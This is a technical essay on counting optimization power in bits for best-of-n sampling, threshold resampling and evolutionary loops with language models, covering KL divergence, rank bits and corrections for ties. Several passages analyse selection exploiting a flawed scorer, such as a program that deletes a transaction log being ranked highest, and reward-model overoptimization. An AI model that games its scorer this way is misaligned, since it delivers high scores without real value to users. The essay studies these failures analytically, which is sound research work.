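# Measuring optimization power in bits for best-of-n sampling and repeated rounds of selection

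## What is counted, and what must be fixed first

Selection improves on the typical output of an imperfect source by generating several candidates, ranking them with a test, and keeping the best. Plant breeders do this, as do engineers who sample many answers from a language model and keep one. Bits, the units of information theory, give a common scale for measuring the strength of selection. Each bit is a factor of two in probability, so a result that the unselected source would match or beat one time in eight counts for three bits. Bits are most useful when success rates are too small for percentages to show a difference. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) gives the example of a component that raises a system's chance of success from 2^−100 to 2^−10. The component looks useless on a plot of success rates, although it provides a gain of 90 bits.

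Suppose a language model reads a description of a scheduling task and writes candidate programs. A scorer, meaning the function, model or test that ranks the candidates, runs each program and returns a number. An engineer is limited to twenty programs. She can use best-of-n with n = 20, drawing twenty programs independently and keeping the one with the highest score. Or she can run five rounds of four. The model writes four programs in the first round, and she asks it for four edited versions of the best one. She then keeps the best of those four and repeats the process until the fifth round.

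Real systems use much the same loop. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) describes it in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which used it to find new mathematical constructions, algorithms and hardware kernels. The experiments in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), on control programs for mobile networks, started from 16 programs and ran 12 rounds of 4 mutations, for a total of 64 proposals. Prompting alone, also with 64 proposals, gained little after its first few draws, while the evolving versions kept improving.

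Repeated rounds of selection differ from a single choice by adding inheritance and variation. Inheritance means that each later round's candidates are made from the previous round's winner. Variation is the change the model introduces when it makes a new candidate from its parent. If the first winner scores 70 and its four edited versions score 61, 70, 72 and 75, the engineer keeps the version that scores 75. If the model had returned four exact copies, all four would score 70, and choosing among them would not raise the score.

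Choosing one program from twenty applies log₂ 20, or 4.32, bits of selection. Choosing one program from four in each of five rounds applies 2 bits per round, or 10 bits in total. Both plans use twenty programs, so the gap between the two figures is a good reason to be careful about what they count.

### Units

The figures just given are selection budgets. A choice among n candidates has a budget of log₂ n bits, regardless of what the choice achieves. Natural logarithms give the budget in nats, where 1 nat is about 1.443 bits, so a choice among twenty candidates has a budget of 3.00 nats.

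KL divergence compares two whole distributions. For each possible output, take the log of how much likelier it became, then average those logs over the outputs of the selected distribution:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x)/p(x)]

Here p is the distribution before selection and q is the distribution after. Suppose the model's programs pass their tests a quarter of the time, and selection raises that to half. Passing becomes twice as likely (+1 bit) and failing becomes two-thirds as likely (−0.585 bits). Passing and failing now each happen half the time, so the divergence is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.585, or about 0.21 bits. If selection always produced a passing program, the divergence would be log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

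### The base distribution, the ranking and the level of description

Optimization power in bits is relative to a base distribution, the distribution of outputs before any selection. For a language model, that usually means the unmodified model's outputs on a given prompt. Other choices can give very different numbers. Robert Hazen and colleagues, in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007), considered ten-letter messages that would bring the fire brigade to the right street corner. They guessed that about 1,000 of the 26^10 possible strings would work, so relative to uniformly random strings, such a message is worth about 37 bits (the chapter prints 36). If the base is instead the messages written by a person trying to report the fire, half of which might work, the same message is worth 1 bit.

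The number of bits also depends on whether the base includes failed samples. In one of the tasks that Oved and colleagues used, a planner for broadcasting data between clouds, only 4,898 of 8,000 independently sampled programs ran well enough to get a score. Leaving the failures out of the base gives the same program 0.71 fewer bits than including them. A loop also requires choosing which distribution to use as the base, because by the second round the model is editing a winner and its outputs no longer follow the original distribution. Using the starting distribution for every round keeps the base fixed.

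The ranking must also be explicit, because the scorer may not rank programs the way people would. On a transaction-scheduling task, Oved and colleagues found that the top program scored five times the baseline by placing 3 of the 300 transactions. That result is extraordinary under the scorer's ranking but close to worthless to anyone who wants the transactions scheduled, so under their ranking it should count for few bits. A figure such as "ten bits" therefore means little unless the scorer is specified.

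We must also fix the level at which outcomes count as different. Suppose the model can write 1,024 texts, all equally likely. A thousand of them crash, and the other 24 run, each behaving differently, with one better than the rest. The best is one of 1,024 texts, which gives 10 bits. If we count behaviours instead and treat "crashes" as a single behaviour, the best is one of 25, which gives 4.64 bits. The results differ because the second count gives every behaviour equal weight. If "crashes" keeps its true base probability of 1000/1024, the answer is 10 bits at either level. The same choice arises in biology. In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) allow types of organism to be genotypes or phenotypes, and their formula counts types equally, so the choice changes the number.

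KL divergence can still count irrelevant differences, even with the true probabilities. Suppose the model opens each program with one of sixteen equally likely comment lines, and every descendant of the first winner keeps that winner's line. Within that run, the comment adds 4 bits to the divergence if it is computed on program texts, but none if it is computed on what the programs do.

### Yudkowsky's measure

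The best-known proposal for counting optimization in bits comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in the essays *Optimization* (2008) and *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a preference ordering over outcomes and a measure that gives each set of outcomes a size. Collect all the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one obtained, divide their size by the size of the whole space, and take the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal. With a base distribution as the measure, this becomes

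rank bits = −log₂ P(a base outcome is at least as good as the one obtained)

The second-best of eight equally likely outcomes gets log₂(8/2) = 2 bits.

Suppose the engineer draws 8,192 fresh programs from the unselected model as a reference sample, and 8 of them score at least as high as her winner. The share is 8/8,192 = 1/1,024, so the winner has 10 rank bits. Because the scale is logarithmic, errors in the count have a small effect. Counting 16 hits instead of 8 would lower the result by only one bit, and ordinary sampling noise on a count of 8 is about half a bit. The sample size also limits how many bits she can measure. With a single hit she could report 13 bits, and with none she could say only that the figure is probably higher.

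Biologists had the formula first, and in 2007 Hazen and colleagues used it under the name functional information, which they credit to Jack Szostak's 2003 work. Peck and Waxman later proved that its equal-weight version is always within 4 bits of the code length saved when the fittest types get the shortest codes, a quantity they define separately. This result helps justify measuring selection in bits, though an error of 4 bits matters far more for a winner with 10 bits than for a genome with thousands.

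### Objections and replies

The measure uses only the order of outcomes, so it leaves out how much better the winner is. In *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong (2012) argued that an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find, but only slightly better than the human one, is nothing to fear. Commenters replied that the small improvement is a fact about the problem. If half of all solutions already achieve 0.99 out of a possible 1, one bit is enough to reach 0.99, and a hundred more can add at most 0.01. The reply seems right, and data from Oved and colleagues fit it. Their last doubling of the pool of independent samples, which added one bit of selection budget, raised the best score by 3.63% on the broadcast planner and by 0.00% on packing circles into a square. Reports that give bits should therefore also give the score.

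*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that an ordering alone cannot rank uncertain prospects. Suppose there are four equally likely programs, and one method always delivers the second-best while another delivers the best or the third-best on a coin flip. The first method scores 1 bit, and the second averages 1.21 bits, the mean of 2 and 0.415. These scores would be the same whether the best program was twice as fast as the second or only slightly faster. Averaging rank bits therefore gives each step up the ranking a value that nobody chose.

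Other objections concern the measure over outcomes. Commenters on the 2008 essay noted that search spaces are often unbounded, and that enlarging one may raise the number of bits without making the problem harder. One commenter compared two tasks that each involve writing ten million bits. If no two adjacent bits may match, there are only two solutions, so the task scores 9,999,999 bits. Writing bits that play as a pleasant song has vastly more solutions and so scores fewer, though the commenter considered it obviously harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only because a person sees the short program that solves it, and that it is the harder task for someone guessing at random against a black-box tester.

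For selection from a language model, most of this force disappears when the model's own outputs are the base. A capable model asked for alternating bits writes them nearly every time, so a success counts for almost no optimization. But figures are then no longer comparable across models. The same program may be a one-in-1,024 result for a weak model, worth 10 bits, and a one-in-four result for a stronger one, worth 2 bits. This is correct for a measure of what selection added, but it makes rank bits a poor measure of how good the program is.

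The comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, 2023), a review of the proposals, debate whether such a baseline is objective, using the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the owner is sure, at 2047 to 1, that the room would stay untidy without the robot, a tidy room counts for 11 bits. Critics objected that those odds exist only in the owner's head. The reply was to make it a controlled experiment by setting up the same messy room twice and leaving the robot out once. This is awkward with rooms but easy with a language model, because anyone can sample the model without the scorer.

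Even with a good baseline, a result of ten rank bits does not mean the odds are 1,023 to 1 that selection took place. A commenter compared that inference to the misuse of p-values, pointing out that if any real optimizer would have reached at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that no optimizer was at work.

The last of the main complaints is that the formula ignores the resources used. It leaves out the number of trials, so exhaustive search gets the maximum score if given enough time. It also leaves out the difficulty of the problem. One of Armstrong's commenters compared solving a subtraction with finding an assignment that makes a logical formula true. Both can have the same chance of a correct guess, and so the same number of bits, although no known method solves the second kind of problem efficiently in general. Armstrong replied that resources matter indirectly, since a system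 that runs out of time achieves nothing and scores zero. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky suggested dividing the bits by the resources used.

Under either answer, a report should still state the resources used. Oved and colleagues measured 16,000 to 39,000 tokens for each proposal in an evolving search, against 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample, a ratio of 5.7 on average. At that ratio, the engineer's four fresh programs and sixteen edited ones use as many tokens as 95 fresh draws, so her single choice has a token-matched budget of 6.57 bits rather than 4.32. How she divides the work also matters. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) found a task on which the search strategy that looked worst with one starting seed was the best with forty.

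### What the alternatives add

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* extends Yudkowsky's measure by averaging it over the outcomes an action might produce, so that it describes a method and not just one lucky or unlucky run. The review's other candidate measures, which try to account for the size of the improvement, do less well.

One proposal replaces the share of base probability with the share of base value. It measures each outcome's utility from the worst outcome up, then takes the fraction of the expected total that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one obtained. The review rejects this because the result depends on the worst outcome listed, even if that outcome is impossible. With four equally likely programs scoring 0, 1, 2 and 3, the best gets −log₂(3/6) = 1 bit. If we add a program that scores −1,000 and never occurs, the best gets almost exactly 2 bits. The review says this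 effect pushes the count towards zero, but by its own definition the count approaches plain rank bits. The proposal also fails in the case that motivated it, where the second-best of three programs was supposed to get more bits when it is nearly as good as the best. The second-best always gets zero bits because the worst program contributes no value.

The other candidate builds on John Wentworth's result that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing a description length, once each outcome gets a probability proportional to 2 raised to its utility. The equivalence holds, but the resulting "bits" are units of utility, so scoring the engineer's programs in transactions per minute instead of per second makes every difference sixty times larger. A commenter on the review proposed reporting the gain in standard deviations of the base distribution instead, which captures the size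 of the gain and doesn't depend on the choice of units. That seems the sensible figure to report alongside bits, at least where the base scores have a well-behaved spread.

### Three questions that share a unit

Even the vocabulary varies. Dovetail, a research group, reserves "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time, by analogy with physics, where Yudkowsky meant a total. More trouble comes from using "bits" for the answers to different questions. How much choice did someone exercise? That is the selection budget. How unlikely was the result? Rank bits answer that. How far did the whole distribution of outputs move? That takes KL divergence. For the engineer's two plans the answers are:

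| | One choice among 20 | Five rounds of four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection budget | 4.32 bits | 10 bits |
| Rank bits, if the winner is in the base's top 1/1,024 | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| KL divergence from the base | 2.95 bits, if no scores tie | depends on inheritance and variation |

The 2.95 comes from the best-of-n formula, log n − (n−1)/n nats, converted to bits. The two 10s in the right-hand column agree by coincidence. Depending on what the edits do, five rounds of four can end in a program much rarer than one in 1,024 or in one that the model would have written at the first attempt. In the left-hand column, the 10 rank bits exceed the budget of 4.32 through luck. Twenty independent draws include a program that good about 2% of the time.

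The three measures give very different values when the scorer is broken. If it returns random numbers, the engineer still chooses among twenty candidates, so her budget is still 4.32 bits. The KL divergence is zero, because the distribution of what she keeps has not changed. Her rank bits, judged afterwards by a working scorer without ties, will average 1.44, as they would for a single unselected draw.

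## Counting the bits in one best-of-n selection

The engineer can calculate the KL divergence for her choice among twenty programs, 2.95 bits, without any data, because it depends only on n when there are no ties. The result would be the same for summaries as for programs, and for a weak model as for a strong one. Deriving it takes little more than the probability that twenty independent draws all fall below a given level.

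### Deriving the formula

We first replace each program's score with its quantile u, the share of base outputs that score no higher. A program with u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of the outputs the model writes without selection. If there are no ties, the quantile of a fresh draw is uniform between 0 and 1, so on average one draw in ten lands in the top tenth. Quantiles keep the ranking, so the same candidate wins and we no longer need the raw scores.

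The winner's quantile is at most t only if all n candidates have quantiles of at most t. Each does so with probability t, so for independent draws the probability is t^n. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile:

n·u^(n−1)

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same step. A counting argument gives the same expression. A program at quantile u wins if it is drawn in one of the n places and the other n − 1 candidates all rank below it. The others all rank below it with probability u^(n−1), so selection makes the program exactly n·u^(n−1) times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

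With four candidates, selection multiplies the probability of an output at quantile u by 4u³. The best outputs become four times as likely (+2 bits), and those at u = 0.9 become 2.9 times as likely (+1.54 bits). The median output becomes half as likely (−1 bit), and one at u = 0.25 falls to a sixteenth of its original probability (−4 bits). The probability is unchanged at about u = 0.63.

KL divergence is the average log of this factor, taken over the winners:

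D = log n + (n−1) · (average of log u)

Integration by parts gives the remaining average:

∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1)·log u du = −∫₀¹ u^(n−1) du = −1/n

Putting −1/n into the line above gives the best-of-n formula:

D = log n − (n−1)/n nats

For twenty candidates, log 20 is 2.996 and 19/20 is 0.95. The difference is 2.046 nats, and multiplying by 1.443 gives 2.95 bits.

The derivation relies on three conditions. First, the draws must be independent. If the engineer asks for twenty programs in a single reply, the later ones may imitate the first, and t^n no longer applies. Second, the scorer must give each output one fixed score. A scorer that returns random numbers breaks this condition, which is why its KL divergence is zero. Third, there must be no ties, which means that no single output, and no group of outputs with the same score, may have positive probability. Text from a language model never quite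 meets this third condition, and the formula is then an upper bound, as Beirami and colleagues proved.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) points out that when the conditions hold, the divergence is the same constant for each prompt, so that constant applies to any set of prompts without averaging.

### Three figures for the same choice

The selection budget for the same choice is log n. The third measure, rank bits, varies from run to run, so we compare its average with the other two. Without ties, the share of base outputs at least as good as the winner is 1 − u, so the winner has −log(1−u) rank bits.

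For a single base draw, −log(1−u) behaves like the lifetime of a light bulb that fails at random after one year on average. The best of n candidates corresponds to the last of n such bulbs to fail. The first failure takes 1/n of a year on average, the next takes a further 1/(n−1), and the last remaining bulb takes a full year. The expected rank measure is therefore the harmonic number

H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n nats

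For four candidates, that is 2.083 nats, or 3.01 bits. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses the same exponential variables to prove results about best-of-n.

| n | KL divergence (bits) | Selection budget (bits) | Expected rank bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.92 | 2.00 | 3.01 |
| 16 | 2.65 | 4.00 | 4.88 |
| 64 | 4.58 | 6.00 | 6.84 |
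| 1000 | 8.52 | 9.97 | 10.80 |

All three grow with log n, and the gaps between them barely change. The KL divergence is (n−1)/n nats below log n. Hilton and Gao (2022), in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, describe log n as the natural first guess, since best-of-n resembles taking the top 1/n of the distribution. Taking exactly the top 1/n would make each output in it n times as likely, which gives a KL divergence of log n. But in 36.5% of runs with 64 candidates, none falls in the top 1/64, so the winner comes from lower down. The difference from log n is already 0.75 nats at n = 4 and never exceeds 1 nat, or 1.44 bits.

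Expected rank bits exceed the budget of log n because lucky runs raise the average. With 64 candidates, the share of base outputs that beat the winner averages 1/65, and a winner with exactly that share would have log₂ 65, or 6.02, rank bits. In about 9% of runs, the share is at least ten times smaller than average, which adds 3.3 bits or more. Only about 2 runs in 100,000 have a share at least ten times larger than average, which subtracts 3.3 bits or more. As n grows, the excess approaches Euler's constant, 0.577 nats, or 0.83 bits.

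An average of six bits in a published report could describe best-of-35 sampling if the figure means rank bits, best-of-64 if it means the budget, or best-of-173 if it means KL divergence.

A single run is also weak evidence about n. The variance of the rank measure is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² nats squared, so its standard deviation is 1.7 bits for four candidates and at most 1.85 bits for any number. An engineer could check the expected rank bits by averaging over 100 prompts, which would reduce the standard error to about 0.18 bits.

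### No output becomes more than n times likelier

The factor n·u^(n−1) is largest at u = 1, where it equals n, so best-of-n cannot make any output more than n times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The selection budget, log₂ n, is therefore also the maximum number of bits that selection can add to any output's log-probability.

The cap matters most for outputs that are rare and harmful. Suppose one program in a million deletes the transaction log, and the scorer wrongly scores an empty log as a finished job, ranking these programs above all others. With 64 candidates, the engineer ends up with such a program at most 64 times in a million, or once in 15,625 choices. With 1,000 candidates, the limit is about once in 1,000.

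The cap can be proved without using the density. The winner is one of the n candidates, so a harmful program can win only if at least one candidate is harmful, and the probability of that is at most n times the base rate. This proof allows ties, noisy scorers and candidates that depend on one another, as long as each candidate taken alone follows the base distribution, so the cap holds in cases where the KL formula fails.

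The cap guarantees little when the base rate is high or n is very large. If 5% of the model's programs delete the log, the cap for twenty candidates is 20 × 5% = 100%, which rules nothing out. The exact worst case is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With a million candidates, a one-in-a-million program would win 63% of the time under the same broken scorer. The cap also applies to each choice separately, so a service that makes a million best-of-64 choices a day could deliver 64 harmful programs where the unselected model would deliver one.

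If a more accurate scorer ranks the log-deleting programs at the median, best-of-64 multiplies their probability by 64 × 2^−63, which is far below the limit, and in practice they are never selected.

KL divergence offers much weaker protection against rare outputs. Best-of-64 has a divergence of 4.58 bits. Another procedure could have the same divergence and delete the log 27.2% of the time, if it otherwise wrote whatever harmless program the base model would have written. Deletion would be 272,000 times as likely as before, an increase of 18.05 bits, but it would add only 0.272 × 18.05, or 4.91 bits, to the average. The harmless programs would be slightly less likely than before and contribute −0.33 bits, which brings the total to 4.58. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves a related result for training with a KL penalty: when the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily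 high scores while being no more useful than the base model.

The Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order α, connect the two measures. Higher orders give more weight to the outputs whose probability rose most. For best-of-n without ties, Mroueh derives

D_α = [1/(α−1)] · log[n^α / (α(n−1) + 1)]

The Rényi divergence approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and log n as α grows without limit. For the engineer's twenty candidates, it is 2.95 bits at order 1, 3.36 bits at order 2 and 4.32 bits at infinite order. A report on typical outputs can use the order 1 figure, but a report on the worst rare output needs the infinite-order figure.

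### Resampling until a score is reached

The engineer might not fix n at all. She could decide that a score of 90 is good enough and keep drawing until a program reaches it. Let p be the pass rate, the share of base outputs that score at least 90. The program she keeps is then a draw from the base distribution restricted to passing programs. Every passing program has become 1/p times likelier, and every failing one has probability zero. Since the log factor is the same for everything she could end up with, the average takes no work:

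D = log(1/p)

Hilton and Gao give this result for the first sample that lands in any chosen subset. It is exact with or without ties, so it suits pass/fail tests, where nearly all outputs tie.

Suppose 128 of the engineer's 8,192 reference programs score at least 90, so she estimates p as 1/64. Her rule has a divergence of 6 bits and takes 64 draws on average. Best-of-64 also takes 64 draws but has a divergence of 4.58 bits, because it has to accept its winner even when none of the draws is in the top 1/64. A threshold rule with a divergence of 4.58 bits would need only about 24 draws on average. A program that passes the engineer's rule is equally likely to rank anywhere in the top 1/64, so its expected rank bits are 6 + 1.44 = 7.44, which is higher than the rule's divergence and higher than the 6.84 expected rank bits for best-of-64.

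The threshold rule has its own drawbacks. The number of draws is unpredictable, and with p = 1/64 about one run in twenty needs more than 190 draws. The engineer must also choose the threshold before she starts, and if she sets it above anything the model can write, the search never ends. She can avoid this by giving up after, say, 200 draws. If she keeps nothing from the runs she abandons, the programs she keeps from the other runs still have a divergence of 6 bits.

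The number of draws from one run does not belong in the best-of-n formula when the engineer samples until a program passes. The formula would give 1.17 bits if the first passing program came on the fifth draw and 5.80 bits if it came on the 150th, but the rule is the same in both runs and its divergence is 6 bits. The correct calculation depends on how the engineer planned to stop, so a report should state the stopping rule along with the count. Under this rule, the n-times cap also becomes a cap of 1/p.

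### Where the formula came from

The largest value in a sample is an order statistic, a value identified by its place in the sorted sample. Before anyone applied the result to language models, Ebrahimi, Soofi and Zahedi (2004) showed in *Information properties of order statistics and spacings* that the KL divergence between an order statistic and the distribution behind the sample doesn't depend on that distribution. It can therefore be calculated once, from uniform samples. Dytso, Cardone and Rush (2020) found the same pattern for the dependence between order statistics in *Measuring Dependencies of Order Statistics*. These results hold for any continuous distribution, where ties have probability zero. For discrete distributions, the values depend on the distribution, and the continuous results are only upper bounds.

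The formula entered work on language models through *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), which trained models to summarize Reddit posts. The paper gives the formula in a footnote and a table caption, without a derivation. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself to score higher, and they wanted to know how far each method had moved from the supervised model they started with. Their table lists 1.2 nats for 8 samples, 3.2 for 64 and 5.2 for 512, which are 1.7, 4.6 and 7.6 bits.

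The base distribution for those figures is the model at temperature 0.7, the setting the researchers used to draw the candidate summaries. This setting makes a model favour its likelier words, so the distance from the same model at its ordinary temperature of 1 would be different from 5.2 nats. A best-of-n figure is directly comparable with one for a trained model only if both use the same sampling settings for the base.

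Hilton and Gao set out the formula in their April 2022 post on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The formula assumes that the base distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single output has positive probability. To study Goodhart's law, they needed to know how much optimization the selection applied for each n and how good the chosen outputs really were. The formula gives the amount of optimization without any sampling.

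### Measuring true value at every n from one pool

The second quantity has to be measured. An appendix to *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a version of GPT-3 that answers questions by browsing the web, describes a method that draws one pool of N samples and averages the true value of the winner over every possible group of n within it. For N = 64 and n = 32, there are about 1.8 × 10^18 such groups. This is better than running best-of-n many times and averaging the true values of the winners, which would give only two winners for n = 32 from the same 64 samples and would need fresh samples for each other n.

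No computer has to list them. Sort the pool by the scorer's ranking, from worst to best. The sample in position i wins every group made up of itself and n − 1 of the i − 1 samples below it, so its weight in the average is

C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The result is an unbiased estimate of the winner's average true value, and the same pool serves for all values of n up to N.

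For example, a scorer might rank five programs that actually process 10, 40, 50, 70 and 30 transactions per second, listed from lowest-ranked to highest-ranked. The top-ranked program is the second slowest, but it exploits a flaw in the scoring.

| n | KL divergence (bits) | Weights on the five programs, worst score first | Estimated true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 40 |
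| 2 | 0.28 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 47 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 44 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 38 |
| 5 | 1.17 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 30 |

Five samples produce a whole curve, which rises at first and then falls as stronger selection favours the program that exploits the scorer. The last row depends on a single program, so estimates for n close to N are very noisy, and the pool should be several times larger than the largest n of interest. All the rows share the same samples, so an unusual program distorts neighbouring rows together, and the curve can look smooth even when the estimates are inaccurate.

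The "true value" must also be estimated. Nakano and colleagues used a second reward model (a model that predicts which answers people prefer), trained on different data from the one that did the selecting. Its predictions matched human preferences well up to n = 64, but they expected it to become too optimistic for large enough n, because strong selection would eventually exploit its errors too.

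In their human comparisons, people preferred the best-of-64 answer, a six-bit selection, to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. The winner should beat a fresh draw on the scorer's own ranking with probability n/(n + 1), because the fresh draw is equally likely to take any place among the n + 1 answers. For 64 candidates that is 98.5%. If the raters had made the selection themselves with perfectly consistent judgement, two candidates would have been enough for 67%. Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among raters. In the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues, pairs of labelers agreed only about 70% of the time on summaries from the supervised models. The rest comes from selecting by a ranking that differs from the raters' own.

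### The price of more bits

Because the divergence grows with log n, each further bit requires about twice as many samples, and each further nat about 2.7 times as many. Hilton and Gao reported that on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats, since by the formula log n must be about 11, and e^11 is 59,874. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran best-of-n with about that many samples, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people.

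The largest divergence that Stiennon and colleagues listed for a model trained by reinforcement learning was 19 nats. Best-of-n would need about 485 million samples per prompt to reach that divergence.

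## Correcting the count for ties, repeated outputs and soft selection

Suppose a language model answers "heads" or "tails" equally often, and the scorer prefers heads. Best-of-10 then returns heads 1,023 times out of 1,024. Selection can at most double the probability of heads, from a half to one, so the KL divergence cannot exceed 1 bit however large n is. The best-of-n formula gives 2.02 bits for ten draws and 8.52 bits for a thousand, and it grows without limit as n increases. Beirami and colleagues use this example in a paper posted in 2024 and published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, and prove that for a language model the formula is only an upper bound.

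The coin doesn't contradict Hilton and Gao's post for OpenAI, which assumes there are no point masses. Later papers applied the formula to text and left that condition out. Gao and colleagues, for instance, wrote that the divergence "can be computed analytically as a function of n". But some newer work gives the formula as an upper bound on the divergence, including *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), which compares the ways optimization exploits a scorer's mistakes.

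### The exact probabilities

Lay all the possible outputs end to end on a line from 0 to 1, worst score first, and give each one a stretch as long as its base probability. Drawing a candidate is then the same as dropping a point on the line at random, and best-of-n returns the output on whose stretch the rightmost of n points lands. Take an output whose stretch runs from a to b. All n points land to the left of b with probability bⁿ, and all of them land to the left of a with probability aⁿ. The output therefore wins with probability

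bⁿ − aⁿ

Beirami and colleagues give an example with three outputs, whose base probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. If these outputs are a program that crashes, a slow one and a fast one, best-of-4 changes their probabilities as follows.

| Program | Stretch | Base probability | Probability after best-of-4 | Change (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes | 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.008 | −5.21 |
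| Slow | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.648 | +0.11 |
| Fast | 0.9 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.344 | +1.78 |

Averaging the last column over the winners gives a KL divergence of 0.64 bits. The formula gives 0.92.

Beirami and colleagues assume that every output has its own score. If several outputs share a score and the engineer picks at random among tied candidates, the group can be treated as a single output. The probability that the winner comes from the group is then bⁿ − aⁿ, where a is the probability that one base sample scores below the group and b is the probability that it scores no higher than the group. Outputs within the group keep their relative probabilities under the base model.

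### Why the formula can only be too high

Without ties, selection multiplies the probability at quantile u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, which rises steadily along the line. When a single output covers a whole stretch, the rise within that stretch disappears, because every point on it stands for the same output. Only the average over the stretch still counts. The formula goes on counting the differences within stretches, and the excess is

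formula − true KL = sum over stretches of (bⁿ − aⁿ) × (KL divergence of the winning point's position within the stretch from a uniform position)

No term in the sum can be negative, which proves the bound. The expression also shows that ties matter less at the bottom of the ranking than at the top, where the winners tend to be. For a tied group at the bottom with total probability b, the excess is bⁿ times the formula's value. On the broadcast planner described earlier, about 39% of the sampled programs failed to run. Treating all the failures as one tied group lowers the count for best-of-4 by 0.02 bits and leaves the count for best-of-20 almost unchanged.

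In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh derives the same bound from the data processing inequality, which states that applying the same operation to samples from two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them. Here the operation turns a point on the line into an output. The argument doesn't require a finite list of outputs or unique scores, so it also covers models that produce images or other continuous data.

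The same reasoning bounds other measures of change. The average factor by which a winner's probability rose is at most n²/(2n−1), which is 10.3 for twenty candidates. The total variation distance, the most that selection can change the probability of any event, is at most 0.47 for four candidates and 0.81 for twenty. KL divergence in the other direction, averaged over the base distribution instead of the selected one, has a much larger bound of n − 1 − log n nats, or 23.1 bits for twenty candidates, because selection makes the model's worse outputs almost impossible. Mroueh calls this reversed quantity "forward KL", while Wahi uses "forward KL" for the ordinary one, so a report should state which distribution the average is taken over.

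### When the correction matters

Let δ be the largest probability the base distribution gives to any single output. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ nats, so the excess is small whenever n²δ is far below 1.

Let ε be the base probability of the best output the model can write. Once nε is well above 1, the engineer almost always finds that output, and more samples change almost nothing. The formula's value still increases with n, so the excess grows without limit, roughly as log(nε).

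Many cases fall between these two tests, and the formula is accurate in nearly all of them. With 1,000 equally likely outputs and n = 100, the theorem allows an error of 19.8 nats, which is more than the formula's value of 3.6 nats, but the actual error is 0.0004 nats. The theorem's bound contains n² because the proof replaces a factor smaller than 1 by 1 near the end. Keeping that factor gives a bound of roughly nδ nats when nδ is small. Beirami and colleagues also state the test loosely in their conclusion as n times the winner's probability, and their calculations for equally likely outputs show the divergence levelling off only when n approaches the number of outputs. The number to check is therefore n times the largest output probability.

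Long texts pass the check easily. Suppose the likeliest version of a 100-token answer has an average probability of 0.8 per token (a token is a word or piece of a word). The whole answer then has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so even with 60,000 samples, nδ is about 0.00001. If the scorer ranks such texts without ties, the formula is almost exact, and the papers that used it for summaries of about a paragraph probably lost no accuracy. The formula fails when answers are short or the scorer is coarse.

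### Pass/fail scorers

Suppose the engineer replaces her numerical score with a test that programs either pass or fail, and one base program in eight passes. All passing programs tie, as do all failing ones, so the line has two stretches. Best-of-n returns a passing program with probability 1 − (7/8)ⁿ, which is 93.1% for n = 20. Selection makes passing 7.45 times as likely (+2.90 bits) and reduces the probability of failing from 87.5% to 6.9% (−3.66 bits). The divergence is 0.931 × 2.90 − 0.069 × 3.66, or 2.44 bits.

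| n | Chance that the winner passes | KL divergence (bits) | Formula (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 41.4% | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 65.6% | 1.11 | 1.74 |
| 20 | 93.1% | 2.44 | 2.95 |
| 64 | 99.98% | 3.00 | 4.58 |
| 1000 | practically 100% | 3.00 | 8.52 |

The ceiling is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, because selection can make a passing program at most eight times as likely. Drawing until a program passes has a divergence of exactly 3 bits. For any scorer, if the outputs tied for the top score have total probability p, best-of-n stays below log₂(1/p) bits.

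The test for δ applies to the total probability of all outputs that share a score, not to the probability of a single program text. Every single text has a probability far below 1/8, so testing texts individually would make the formula look valid when it isn't. Unit tests, exact-match grading and five-point rating scales all create large groups of outputs with the same score.

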